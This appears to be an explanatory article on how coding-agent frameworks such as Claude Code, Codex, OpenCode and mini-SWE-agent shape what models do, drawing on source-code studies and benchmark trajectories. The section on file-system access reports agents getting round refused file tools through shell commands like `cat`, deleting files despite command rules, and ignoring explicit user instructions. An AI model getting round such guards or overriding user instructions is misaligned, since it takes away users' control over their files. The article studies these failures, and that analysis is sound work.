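# How the agent framework changes what coding models do with the same task

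## What an agent framework is and what it controls

A coding agent is a language model working inside software, called the agent framework, that lets it read files, run commands and change code. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. When it requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, the framework carries it out and passes the result back as text. Agent frameworks are also called "scaffolds" or "harnesses", though some people distinguish the two. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as the material the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the code that calls the model and runs the loop of requests and results. An "evaluation harness" is a separate program that runs a benchmark and grades the results.

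The same model can run in many frameworks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run in the company's own framework, Claude Code, and in frameworks from universities and open-source projects. Anyone who tests "an agent" is therefore testing the model and the framework together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A configuration is one model in one framework with fixed settings, and it is difficult to work out how much of its behaviour comes from the model and how much from the framework.

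### One pass through the loop

The core of a coding agent is a small loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent called Ark whose complete loop takes 18 lines of Python. Commercial products put far more code around the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The framework starts by assembling a prompt, the text sent to the model. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and their arguments, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the user has saved for the project, and the current directory's path. The user's request comes last, for example a request to add a diagram to the project's README file.

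The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. Here it might request the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Nothing happens on the computer until the framework reads the request and runs the command. The framework then appends both the request and the command's output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The model retains nothing from the first call, so it produces its next request from the longer text. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. When the model replies with a message and no tool request, Codex treats the job as finished and returns control to the user.

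(A warning about the word "turn": Bolin and Anthropic use it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, while many researchers count each single action as a turn. "Step" is the safer word for one pass through the loop.)

At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text the framework sent it.

### Six frameworks

Codex, whose source code is public, is one of six frameworks that often appear in research on coding agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 frameworks but excludes Claude Code because its source code is not public. OpenCode, an open-source command-line agent, had the most GitHub stars of the 13.

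The other three have closer ties to research. SWE-agent dates from 2024. Its paper, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), argued that language models need an interface of their own, much as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. The framework gave the model a small set of special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Members of the same team later built mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and only one tool, the standard Linux command shell bash. More capable models no longer need many of the special tools, according to the project's page on the Python package index (PyPI, *mini-swe-agent*). OpenHands is a larger open-source system. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was rebuilt around a permanent log of every action and result. Its default tools in July 2026 were a terminal,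 a file editor, a task tracker and a browser, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

### What the framework decides

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. Ark's has 33 lines, more than its loop. It specifies the format of the model's replies, lists the permitted actions and sets rules of conduct. One rule requires the model to read a file before changing it. Valente added this rule after seeing the model write changes to files it had never opened.

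Tools are the actions that the framework offers the model. Ark has five: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. The test tool always runs the same command, so the model cannot run a single test or use a different test program. In a framework with a general shell, the model can do both, because it can run almost any command a developer could type.

A feedback channel is any way the framework shows the model the result of an action, such as command output, confirmation of an edit, or an error message. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so SWE-agent adds a message that the command ran and produced no output. The framework can also send feedback the model didn't request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code inserts a note when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

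The prompt grows with every step, and each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Context management is the framework's rules for shortening, summarising or dropping earlier text as the window fills. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the conversation nears the limit, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. Ark sends only the four most recent steps, even when the window is far from full, plus an automatic list of the files the model has read and the searches it has run.

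The framework also needs a stopping rule. Usually the loop ends when the model signals that it is done or when a budget of steps or money runs out. Frameworks differ in what they do with unfinished work. In their tests of SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues set a budget of $4 per task, and the framework automatically submitted whatever edits existed when a run went over it. Ark stops with an error when it reaches its limit and submits no patch, so a half-finished repair that SWE-agent would have submitted for grading is lost.

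All this happens in a workspace, which is the directory the agent works in and everything it creates there. That includes the repair, test scripts, logs and stray copies of files. It can also include hundreds or thousands of files from installed third-party packages, which is called dependency sprawl.

The trajectory is the recorded sequence of a run's actions and the responses to them. It is the main source for finding out what an agent did, but it may not match what was in the model's prompt. In mini-SWE-agent the two are identical because the framework only adds to the history. If a framework summarises or drops text, the full trajectory can contain a warning or a file listing that was no longer in the prompt when the model made a mistake.

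### One bug, two frameworks

The following example is invented, but its central contrast, between edits that display their result and edits that don't, comes from Yang and colleagues.

A small web shop has a file called `pricing.py`, which includes these lines:

```
11  def shipping(total):
12      if total > 50:
13          return 0
14      return 5
15
16  def gift_card(total):
17      if total > 50:
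18          return 10
19      return 0
```

A customer complains that the shop charged 5 euros to ship an order of exactly 50 euros, which should have shipped free. The correct fix changes `>` to `>=` on line 12 and leaves line 17 alone, because gift cards are only for orders above 50 euros.

The same model receives this task in two frameworks. The first offers only a shell. The second has separate tools for searching, viewing and editing, and its edit tool replaces a given range of lines. The model has different options from the start because the first prompt lists different tools.

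In the shell-only framework, the model runs `grep -rn -A 3 "def shipping" .`, which finds the function and prints it with the three lines that follow. This single command locates and displays the faulty code, but its output stops at line 14. In the second framework, the model calls the search tool, gets back a file name and a line number, and opens the file there. The viewer shows the surrounding lines, including the part about gift cards. The model now also has different information in the two runs, and the second run took an extra step to get it.

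Next, the model edits the file. With only a shell, it might run `sed -i 's/total > 50/total >= 50/' pricing.py`, which searches and replaces throughout the file. This changes line 17 as well as line 12 and prints nothing. In the second framework, the model replaces line 12 with the edit tool, which returns the updated section of the file, showing that the gift-card rule is unchanged.

The model in the shell-only run may now run `git diff`, which lists all changes to the project, and find the second change. It may run the tests, which will expose the mistake only if one of them covers a gift card on an order of exactly 50 euros. It may also finish without doing either.

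The frameworks don't force these outcomes. A more careful `sed` command would have changed only line 12, and if the second framework also allows shell commands, as SWE-agent does, the model there could have made the same mistake. The framework affects which action is easiest and whether the model sees the results without having to check.

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare configurations on shared sets of tasks with automatic tests. SWE-bench draws its tasks from real GitHub issues in popular Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. A fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. The benchmark accepts any framework, which makes it hard to compare models alone, so the SWE-bench team keeps a separate leaderboard where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

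*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) is a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, with 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects. Many of the problems require changes across several files and could take a professional hours or days.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, such as compiling software, configuring systems or training a model. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories. It also has its own simple framework, Terminus 2, which sends keystrokes to a terminal that stays open, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

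### Actions, cost and solve rate

An agent framework may change what the model does, how much the run costs, or how often the result passes the tests. An effect on one of these implies little about the others.

The web shop example shows how two frameworks can lead to different actions and still have the same solve rate, the share of tasks whose result passes the benchmark's tests. Suppose the shell-only run goes straight from its edit to the tests, and no test covers gift cards at 50 euros. It has then taken three actions where the other run took four, probably at a lower cost. Both runs pass, even though one of the two shops now has a new bug.

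Measuring a model's actions also takes different evidence from measuring its solve rate. The trajectory shows which files the model read, how it edited them, and whether and when it ran the tests. The solve rate is based on the final state of the code.

Cost means money, time or tokens (the short chunks of text that models process and by which providers usually charge). It depends heavily on the framework because the loop resends its history at every step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the framework drops nothing, a 20-step run ends with a prompt of 20,000 tokens but has sent 210,000 in total (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000). Providers can reuse earlier computation when the start of the prompt is unchanged, which removes much of the expense, but Bolin notes that even listing the tools in a different order prevents this. Published cost figures may not be comparable, because Yang and colleagues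 averaged cost over solved tasks only, which leaves out what the failed runs used, whereas Valente counted tokens for every task.

To separate the framework's effect from the model's, researchers need a same-model comparison, in which the model and the tasks stay fixed and only the framework, or one part of it, changes. Even in such a comparison, results vary somewhat between runs of the same configuration because models do not produce identical output each time. This run-to-run noise can look like an effect of the framework if each task gets only one attempt. The framework's effect may also differ from one model to another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, an edit tool that helps a model that often makes editing mistakes could be a needless extra step for a model that rarely makes them.

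## What the source code shows about how frameworks differ

The two frameworks in the web shop example differed almost only in their tools. Real frameworks differ in many ways at once, and most have public code, so anyone can check how. Rombaut started with 22 candidate agents found through SWE-bench leaderboards, GitHub popularity and surveys of the field, and kept the 13 that were built for coding, had readable source code and were not near-copies of another agent.

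Rombaut then picked one fixed version of each agent and traced its main loop with help from AI coding assistants, noting a file and line number for every claim. A later check of 296 claims confirmed 267 and corrected 19, mostly line numbers that had shifted. Rombaut did both the reading and the checking, so the judgement calls depend on one person's view.

Of the comparison's 12 dimensions, three concern control of the loop, five concern tools and the environment, and four concern history, saved memory and model choice. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so any claim about how these differences affect behaviour is an inference from how the code works.

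### Who decides the next step

In nine of the 13 agents, including Codex, OpenCode, SWE-agent and OpenHands, the model picks every action. In Aider, a command-line tool for programmers who work alongside the model, the user decides which files the model sees. The model has no tools, so it can't search the project or open a file the user left out. Aider does automatically give it an outline of the code, ranked by how central each file is.

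In Agentless, the framework's own code sets the order of the steps. It runs ten scripts that narrow the search from files to functions to lines, prompt the model for 20 separate patches and pick one by majority vote. AutoCodeRover also splits the work into phases. The model first searches with eight read-only tools, then writes a patch without access to search tools.

This probably matters most for finding the bug. A model that controls its own loop can spend 30 steps in the wrong part of the project, but it can also go back and look elsewhere. In Agentless, each stage sees only what the previous one selected, so later stages can't add a faulty file that the first one missed. In Aider, a missing file is the user's mistake. The number of files a model opens before its first edit would therefore mean something different in each of the three frameworks.

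Frameworks also give the model different starting information. Goose, another open-source agent, gives the model a tree of the project's files at the start, while OpenCode preloads nothing, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). A model in OpenCode would presumably spend its first steps listing the project's directories itself.

### Tools and helper models

The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, a research agent that explores alternative sequences of actions (a typical session has about 15 tools). The models' abilities differ less than these counts suggest. Every framework in which the model controls the loop lets it read, search, edit and run code, and mini-SWE-agent covers all four with bash. The frameworks differ in which way of doing each is easiest. Moatless Tools is the only one of the 13 frameworks with dedicated tools for testing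 or checking code, and a model may run tests more often when every prompt lists a test tool than when it has to come up with the command itself.

Frameworks may also steer the model from one tool to another. In July 2026, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven frameworks for *Harness Engineering* (2026), including a snapshot of Claude Code's source that had circulated since March. Claude Code's instructions tell the model not to use the shell when a dedicated tool exists, so reading a file tends to appear as a call to the read tool in Claude Code and as `cat` in mini-SWE-agent. A researcher who counted shell commands would find a large difference between two runs in which the model read the same files.

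OpenCode changes its tools to suit the model. GPT models get a patch tool copied from Codex instead of the ordinary edit and write tools. OpenCode also chooses one of nine base prompts based on the model's name. Two models running in OpenCode may therefore have different tools and instructions, which makes them harder to compare.

"The same model" can be ambiguous too, because ten of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study can use more than one model. Aider has a cheaper model summarise old conversation, Codex has a second model score the risk of tool calls, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a router that can choose a different model for each request. If the cheaper model leaves a detail out of its summary, the main model may make a mistake that appears to be its own fault. A same-model comparison needs to keep the helper models the same too, or at least report them.

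### History and test feedback

Rombaut found seven ways of dealing with a full context window. mini-SWE-agent does nothing and crashes. SWE-agent can keep the first and most recent command outputs and drop those in between. OpenCode first removes old tool outputs, keeping the latest 40,000 tokens, and writes a summary only if that isn't enough. Gemini CLI has the model check its summary for lost information. Cline lets the model itself ask for a summary.

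Frameworks also differ in when they compress the history. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Gemini CLI starts when the history passes half of the model's token limit, while Claude Code waits until about 13,000 tokens remain. With a usable window of 200,000 tokens, Gemini CLI would start at 100,000 tokens and Claude Code at about 187,000. A model that needs 150,000 tokens for a task would therefore work from a summary in Gemini CLI and from the full record in Claude Code. If the summary leaves out details, the model might reread files, repeat a failed command or forget something the user asked for.

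There is some evidence for the last of these. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 28 of them the user's instructions had dropped out of the context. (The reports can't show how often this happens, since people rarely report runs that went well.)

Frameworks differ even more in how they handle test feedback. After the model edits a file, Aider can run a code checker and the project's tests. If either fails, Aider sends the errors back to the model, up to three times by default. In mini-SWE-agent, these checks run only if the model decides to run them. Hermes, a newer open-source agent from Nous Research, also leaves the choice to the model until it tries to finish. If the model has changed code but has no fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes continues the loop.

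One mode of Agentless, for Anthropic's models, is at the other extreme. It answers every call to the edit tool with "File is successfully edited". Agentless collects the edits and applies them afterwards, so the model gets no feedback when an edit fails to match the file.

These designs most directly affect how many mistakes the model gets a chance to fix. They also affect what a count of test runs measures. A model that would never run tests on its own would still have a well-tested trajectory in Aider, because the framework runs them.

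### What the model reads before the task

Most of the first request to the model comes from the framework. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured this request in 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code, which Alibaba based on Gemini CLI. They installed each release in a fresh container with an empty working directory, entered the same 21-character prompt, and intercepted the request with a local server.

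The framework's text sits in up to three places:

- A top-level instruction field, which usually holds the system prompt. Qwen Code's request format has no such field, so its instructions travel as messages.
- An ordered list of messages. This contains the user's prompt, but also text from the framework, such as facts about the environment.
- A separate list of tool definitions, including a description of each tool.

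In Codex, the user's words come last, as Bolin described, but Claude Code adds a message after them that lists the available "skills" (packaged instructions the model can load when needed). Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. They also sometimes insert a reply the model never wrote, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", under the model's name.

In the latest releases, these requests ranged from about 29,000 characters in OpenCode to 125,000 in Qwen Code. Comparing only the system prompts would miss much of the text the model receives. Claude Code's request had 74,078 characters, with only 9,517 in the system prompt and 57,346 in its 20 tool definitions. The description of one tool, for coordinating several agents, was longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions, and Claude Code sent it even though the test prompt had nothing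 to do with that tool. Tool definitions also made up most of the request in Qwen Code and OpenCode, but only 41% in Codex and 19% in Gemini CLI.

Some of this text concerns the code the model writes. In 186 of the 493 captured releases of Claude Code, the instruction was to add no comments unless the user asked for them. In more recent releases, it is to match the comment density of the existing code. The same model could therefore write visibly different code for the same task depending on the release, and a researcher who recorded only the model's name could not explain the difference.

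Changes to the tool list could affect the steps a model takes. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for finding the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The model then had to look up many of its tools before it could use them, until the next release restored the definitions a day later.

Such large changes are rare, and only 29% of updates changed any instruction or tool definition. But the frameworks have become less alike over time. In June 2025, 87% of the segments (roughly, sentences) in OpenCode's instructions matched Claude Code's word for word. By August 2026, at least 95% of each framework's segments appeared in none of the other four.

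Developers expect the wording to matter. Paixão and colleagues looked for the reasons behind changes in the four open-source agents, and about a third of the changes with a stated reason were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour. One change to Gemini CLI was meant to stop it from editing files when the user had only asked a question. We can't tell from the study whether that worked, because it captured only the first request and never let the model do a task. Because the directory was empty, there were also no project instructions to add to the framework's own or conflict with them.

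Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex now downloads its model-specific prompts from OpenAI's servers and keeps a built-in copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change what the model reads without releasing a new version, so two runs of the same release may use different instructions.

### Access to the file system

Zhong and colleagues compared the guards that six widely used products place on their built-in file tools and on the shell.

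| Framework | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
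| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

A sandbox limits which files a command can touch. "Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the framework asks the user whether to run it again outside it.

The rules for file tools don't apply to the shell. If the read tool refuses to open a file, the model can try `cat`, and this kind of loophole contributed to 77 of the 290 misuse reports. Shell rules match the text of a command rather than its effect, so a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. Strict rules for file tools may therefore push a model towards the shell, where it gets different feedback.

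The guards can also add steps. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 small file tasks, told them to use shell commands, and had a program approve every request for permission. Claude Code needed 1.0 tool calls per task. Codex needed 1.8 because it first tried commands inside its sandbox and had to repeat the ones that failed. Gemini CLI needed 2.9 and completed only 75% of the tasks, mostly because its rules blocked access outside the project.

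These three agents ran different models, so the framework can't explain all the differences between them, although the guards do cause the repeated commands and refused paths. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI allow a better comparison because both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were almost equal in tool calls (1.0 and 1.1) and success (98% and 96%), but Copilot interrupted the user 1.3 times per task and Claude Code 0.9 times. On tasks this simple, the choice of framework affected the user's experience more than the model's actions.

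Most benchmarks bypass permission requests altogether. A guard that slows an agent down on someone's laptop may have no effect on its published score.

### What the code leaves open

OpenCode's description of its edit tool warns the model that an edit will fail unless it has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none, so a model can ignore the warning and edit the file anyway. The source code doesn't show how often models follow the warning or ignore it.

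The same goes for any instruction that no mechanism enforces. In 38 of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model ignored an explicit instruction from the user, so it may not always obey the framework's instructions either. Even a mechanism may go unused. A summary routine has no effect on a task that fits easily into the context window, and a tool has little effect if the model never calls it.

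Settings are another reason the source code doesn't fully show what happens in a run. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI among the agents without a sandbox, while Zhong and colleagues list its sandbox as optional. They probably differ because the sandbox is off by default. In Moatless Tools, one setting determines whether the model follows a single sequence of actions or explores a tree of alternatives. Readers can't tell from the framework's name which settings the researchers used.

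Reading the source code also can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Frameworks that set the sequence of steps often index the code for the model to search, while those that let the model choose its steps mostly offer plain text search. If the same model found a bug faster in AutoCodeRover than in OpenHands, either the set sequence or the indexed search could be the reason.

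## How agents create, edit and leave files under different frameworks

A framework's source code shows which ways of handling files it makes easy, but finding out which ones a model uses requires recorded runs. Many of the differences in these runs are in files that nobody asked for, such as installed packages, throwaway scripts and the remains of abandoned repairs. Benchmark scores mostly don't reflect these files, because a program can pass its tests whatever else is in the directory.

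### Dependency sprawl

The files an agent leaves behind are easiest to see when the workspace starts out empty. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation...* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLI-Tool-Bench, a benchmark in which agents start with an empty workspace and recreate 94 real command-line programs in Python, JavaScript or Go. For each program, the agent got a description based on the original's README file, the full help text and one working example of each kind of command, but no code or suggested file structure. Runs had no step or token limit and ended when the agent signalled that it was done.

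The grading doesn't depend on how the agent organises its code or how many files it writes. A program runs the same commands in the agent's version and in the human-written original, each in its own container, and compares the exit codes, file changes and printed output.

Seven models attempted every task once in OpenHands and once in mini-SWE-agent, for a total of 1,316 runs. Most final workspaces were small, with a median of one to three files for every model, while the human originals varied much more in size. GPT-5.4 never left more than 16 files and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never more than 10, but several other models occasionally left hundreds or more, up to 1,629.

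In the extreme cases, Hu, Wang and colleagues found directories of installed packages, whose code the agents hadn't written. These were either `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep their libraries, or a Python virtual environment, which gives one project its own set of packages.

An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. An agent writes a small Python program that converts dates and needs one third-party library. The program consists of `convert.py` and `pyproject.toml`, a file that describes the package. If the agent simply runs `pip install`, the library goes into the system's Python directory, and the workspace still has two files. If the agent first creates a virtual environment inside the workspace, as many Python guides recommend, the workspace might look like this:

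```
convert.py                                      1 file
pyproject.toml                                  1 file
.venv/   pip, the package installer           900 files
         the date library                      60 files
         four packages the library needs      240 files
```

That makes 1,202 files, of which the agent wrote two. The program is the same in both cases and would get the same grade.

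The framework seemed to determine how cluttered the workspace became for two of the seven models. GLM-5 and Kimi-k2.5 kept compact workspaces in OpenHands but had severe dependency sprawl in mini-SWE-agent. Both also scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, so the clutter did no obvious harm. Hu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the frameworks' prompt structure and feedback are responsible for the difference in clutter.

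One case in the paper suggests how feedback could affect how many packages agents collect. In a task called mol-lang, a library was missing. The agents in mini-SWE-agent read a brief error message, ran the package manager and continued. The agents in OpenHands often opened the browser tool instead and got many pages of HTML, which overwhelmed their context windows. An agent that installs every missing library will probably collect more packages than one that reads about the problem instead. But this is a single task, and the paper doesn't report where the packages ended up.

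### Why the cause remains open

Each model attempted each task only once per framework, which is a bigger problem for rare, extreme outcomes than for medians. Suppose that 1% of runs create a virtual environment inside the workspace, whatever the framework. The chance of at least one such run in 94 is 61% (1 − 0.99^94). If the same configuration went through the benchmark twice, there would be a 48% chance that exactly one of the two sets included such a run, and it would look as if something had changed. If, for example, a third of the workspaces were affected, run-to-run noise couldn't plausibly explain the result. The paper calls the sprawl severe but doesn't report how many of the 94 runs had it.

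Even if the difference is real, nobody has tested which part of the framework causes it. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent differ in their system prompts, tools, feedback and context management. To show that the prompt matters, someone would have to change only mini-SWE-agent's prompt and count the files again.

Other possible explanations have little to do with prompts or feedback. GLM-5 took 39 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 26 in OpenHands, so it had more chances to install something in mini-SWE-agent. This doesn't explain the difference for Kimi-k2.5, which took 49 and 47. The count may also have missed some files because of where they were saved. A notable share of runs, particularly in OpenHands, left no valid files, mostly because the agent wrote to a made-up path outside the workspace or a safety filter stopped the run. If some agents in OpenHands also put their packages outside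 the workspace, their workspaces would look compact only because the count missed those packages.

It is also unclear whether the agents had network access. Hu, Wang and colleagues state that they disabled it during the runs, yet they describe agents opening web pages and installing packages. If only one framework's container could reach a package server, that alone might produce the sprawl. Creating a virtual environment doesn't require network access, though, because Python ships with a copy of pip.

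### Throwaway scripts

Agents that fix bugs in existing projects produce a different kind of clutter. A typical agent writes a short script to reproduce the bug, runs it, and then writes almost the same script again with a few lines changed. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Purdue University counted how often this happens across 1,200 trajectories. They ran four configurations once on each of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The configurations were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mini-SWE-agent with each of Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus.

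A script counted as a near-duplicate if it had at least five lines of code and a similarity of at least 0.60 to an earlier script. Similarity is the number of lines the two scripts share divided by the number of distinct lines across both. For example, two 20-line scripts with 15 lines in common have 25 distinct lines between them, so their similarity is 15/25, or 0.60.

With Sonnet 4.6, near-duplicates occurred 0.43 times per task in Claude Code and 2.54 times in mini-SWE-agent. They affected 21% of tasks and made up 1% of the cost in Claude Code, compared with 51% and 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Only two tasks in Claude Code had six or more near-duplicates, while 42 to 66 tasks did in mini-SWE-agent, depending on the model. The solve rates were similar, at 76.7% in Claude Code and 74.3% in mini-SWE-agent.

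This comparison used only one run per task, but the gap appears again in other data from the same study. Hu, Jiang and colleagues later ran the unmodified configurations three times on the benchmark's remaining 200 tasks. Their figures imply about 0.35 near-duplicates per task in Claude Code and 3.5 in mini-SWE-agent, an even larger gap.

The study proposes two main causes, one of which is a sentence in Claude Code's system prompt: "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." mini-SWE-agent has no such rule. Agents created 0.21 draft files per task in Claude Code and between 2.72 and 7.07 in mini-SWE-agent. Only two of the 300 tasks in Claude Code had any near-duplicate scripts saved as files.

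The rule convincingly explains the missing files, but it explains the missing duplicates less well, because the model can still pass code directly to Python on the command line and retype it each time. In one Django task in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 wrote four inline scripts of 23 to 29 lines, with 21 lines in common. All four set up the same database and checked the same query. If the code had been in a file, the model could have changed a few lines and run it again. The rule is meant to keep the workspace tidy, but it may sometimes make the run longer.

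The other proposed cause is the edit tool. In mini-SWE-agent, models often write a script just to change another file. While working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, MiniMax-M3 created `patch.py` at step 55, `patch2.py` at step 93 and `patch3.py` at step 113. All three scripts open a file, replace some text and save the file, and only the text differs. In Claude Code, the model could have made each change with the edit tool, leaving no script to count.

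Part of the gap therefore comes from what counts as a script, but probably not all of it. In all four configurations, most of the inline near-duplicates (81% to 93%) were probes that print some value, and a model needs such probes in either framework.

The two frameworks were much closer on repeated test runs, which nothing in Claude Code's prompt discourages. Sonnet 4.6 reran tests on unchanged code 2.09 times per task in Claude Code and 2.51 times in mini-SWE-agent. This is what we'd expect if the instructions and tools caused the other differences, although it doesn't show which of them matters.

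Two features of the study complicate the comparison between frameworks. First, Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own context, and these subagents ran on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accounted for nearly 20% of model calls on the later 200 tasks, so this isn't strictly a same-model comparison. The subagents mostly explored the code, though, so they may have had little effect on the scripts. Second, simple rules could classify over 99% of the steps in Claude Code, but GPT-5.1 had to classify 31% of Sonnet's steps in mini-SWE-agent. These labels determine which steps are searched for duplicate scripts.

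### Rereading code around an edit

In the invented web shop example, one edit printed nothing and the other displayed the changed lines. The Purdue trajectories show what real agents do in these situations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues looked for times when an agent read at least five lines that an earlier read had covered in full, and counted how many of these repeats came directly before or after an edit.

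The count was 56 in Claude Code, while the three counts in mini-SWE-agent ranged from 274 to 374. The lowest of these, for Sonnet 4.6, is almost one per task, compared with about one for every five tasks in Claude Code.

In a Django run, Qwen-3.5 Plus tried to change a function with `sed -i` at step 40, but the command failed without an error message. At step 41, the model reread the function, which it had already seen at step 29, and found it unchanged. It then wrote a Python script to make the edit. Claude Code's edit tool returns the updated code, so a model that uses it has less reason to reread the code after an edit.

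The reread at step 41 was sensible, because the model might otherwise have submitted its work without the repair in place. The extra work is better attributed to an edit command that gives no feedback than to carelessness by the model.

Line numbers also seem to affect how often agents reread files. `cat` prints a file without them, so agents in mini-SWE-agent often read a whole file and then read part of it again with `grep -n` or `sed -n` to find the exact lines. Claude Code's read tool numbers the lines. Agents reread a file with nothing but other reads in between 171 times in Claude Code and between 255 and 897 times in mini-SWE-agent.

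Claude Code's subagents return a summary of what they found without the code itself, so the main agent often has to open the same file again. This accounted for half of all rereads in Claude Code, and it can't happen in mini-SWE-agent, which has no subagents.

### Editing tools and the shell

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), by Badertdinov and Golubev of the cloud company Nebius, shows how strongly the framework affects the way a model edits. It covers a much larger collection of runs, with 143,209 trajectories from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws on recent activity in public code repositories. Most of the runs used a generic framework similar to SWE-agent, but a few models also ran in Claude Code or Codex. A program sorted every tool call by what it did, such as searching, reading, editing or testing, so `cat` and a dedicated read tool both count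 as reading.

In the generic framework, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the framework's editing tools, compared with 92.4% in Claude Code. It made another 24.4% by redirecting text from the shell into a file, compared with 5.4% in Claude Code. The share of reads that went through a dedicated tool changed even more, from 5.5% in the generic framework to 90.5% in Claude Code.

The generic framework evidently had a working edit tool too, since Opus used it for more than a third of its edits. So having an edit tool doesn't by itself explain the gap. An obvious possible explanation is Claude Code's instruction to avoid the shell when a dedicated tool can do the job, but the study didn't vary that instruction.

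Badertdinov and Golubev don't give the reasoning effort for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. (This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.) For Opus 4.8, they report results at high effort in both frameworks, on the same 110 tasks:

| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | Generic framework | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 |
| Actions that read files | 25.8% | 23.9% |
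| Actions that change files | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Actions that inspect changes, such as `git diff` | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Reads that use `sed -n` | 61.0% | 2.8% |
| Edits that use a Python script | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The model spent about the same share of its actions on reading in both frameworks, and the same was true of editing, but its methods differed. In the generic framework, it mostly read files by printing a range of lines with `sed -n`, which it almost never did in Claude Code.

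Inspections and rereading may have dropped for similar reasons. If the edit tool has just displayed the new code, the agent has less need to run `git diff`. Something else in Claude Code could also be the cause, and we can't tell which from the table.

Raising the effort of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from low to extra high increased the number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs that inspected the changes after the last edit from 13% to 67%. But it had little effect on how the model read and edited files: `sed -n` stayed between 2.4% and 3.6% of reads, and Python scripts never exceeded 0.3% of edits. The effort setting for Opus 4.7 is missing, but a different setting is therefore unlikely to account for the 55-point gap in its edits.

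The sorting program makes mistakes. The authors checked its output for 500 actions against labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. The program matched 82.4% of the labels for the main action type and 96.6% of those for read mode (whether a read opens a file directly or continues an earlier view). It did worse on whether an action concerned a test file or other code (77.0%) and on whether it created, edited or deleted something (68.8%). No humans labelled the actions, so the check would miss any mistake that the models and the program share.

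Given these error rates, small differences in the table mean little, and the study is a poor source for how many files agents create. The large gaps should still hold. Edits inside long shell commands are easier to miss than calls to a named edit tool. Missing them would make the share of native edits look too high, probably more so in the generic framework, where shell edits are common. If so, the true gap would be larger than the table shows.

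### Differences between models in the same framework

A framework doesn't completely override a model's editing habits. In the generic framework, GPT-5.5 made 69.0% of its edits with Python scripts and 0.5% with the native editing tool. In Codex, native edits rose to 30.9%, but Python scripts still made up 54.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 used Python for fewer than 5% of its edits in either of its frameworks. The framework shifted both models towards native tools, but to very different degrees, so its effect depends on the model.

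Habits also change between versions of a model. In the generic framework, Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` for 6.9% of its reads, and Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%. This difference is nearly as large as the one between frameworks for Opus 4.8.

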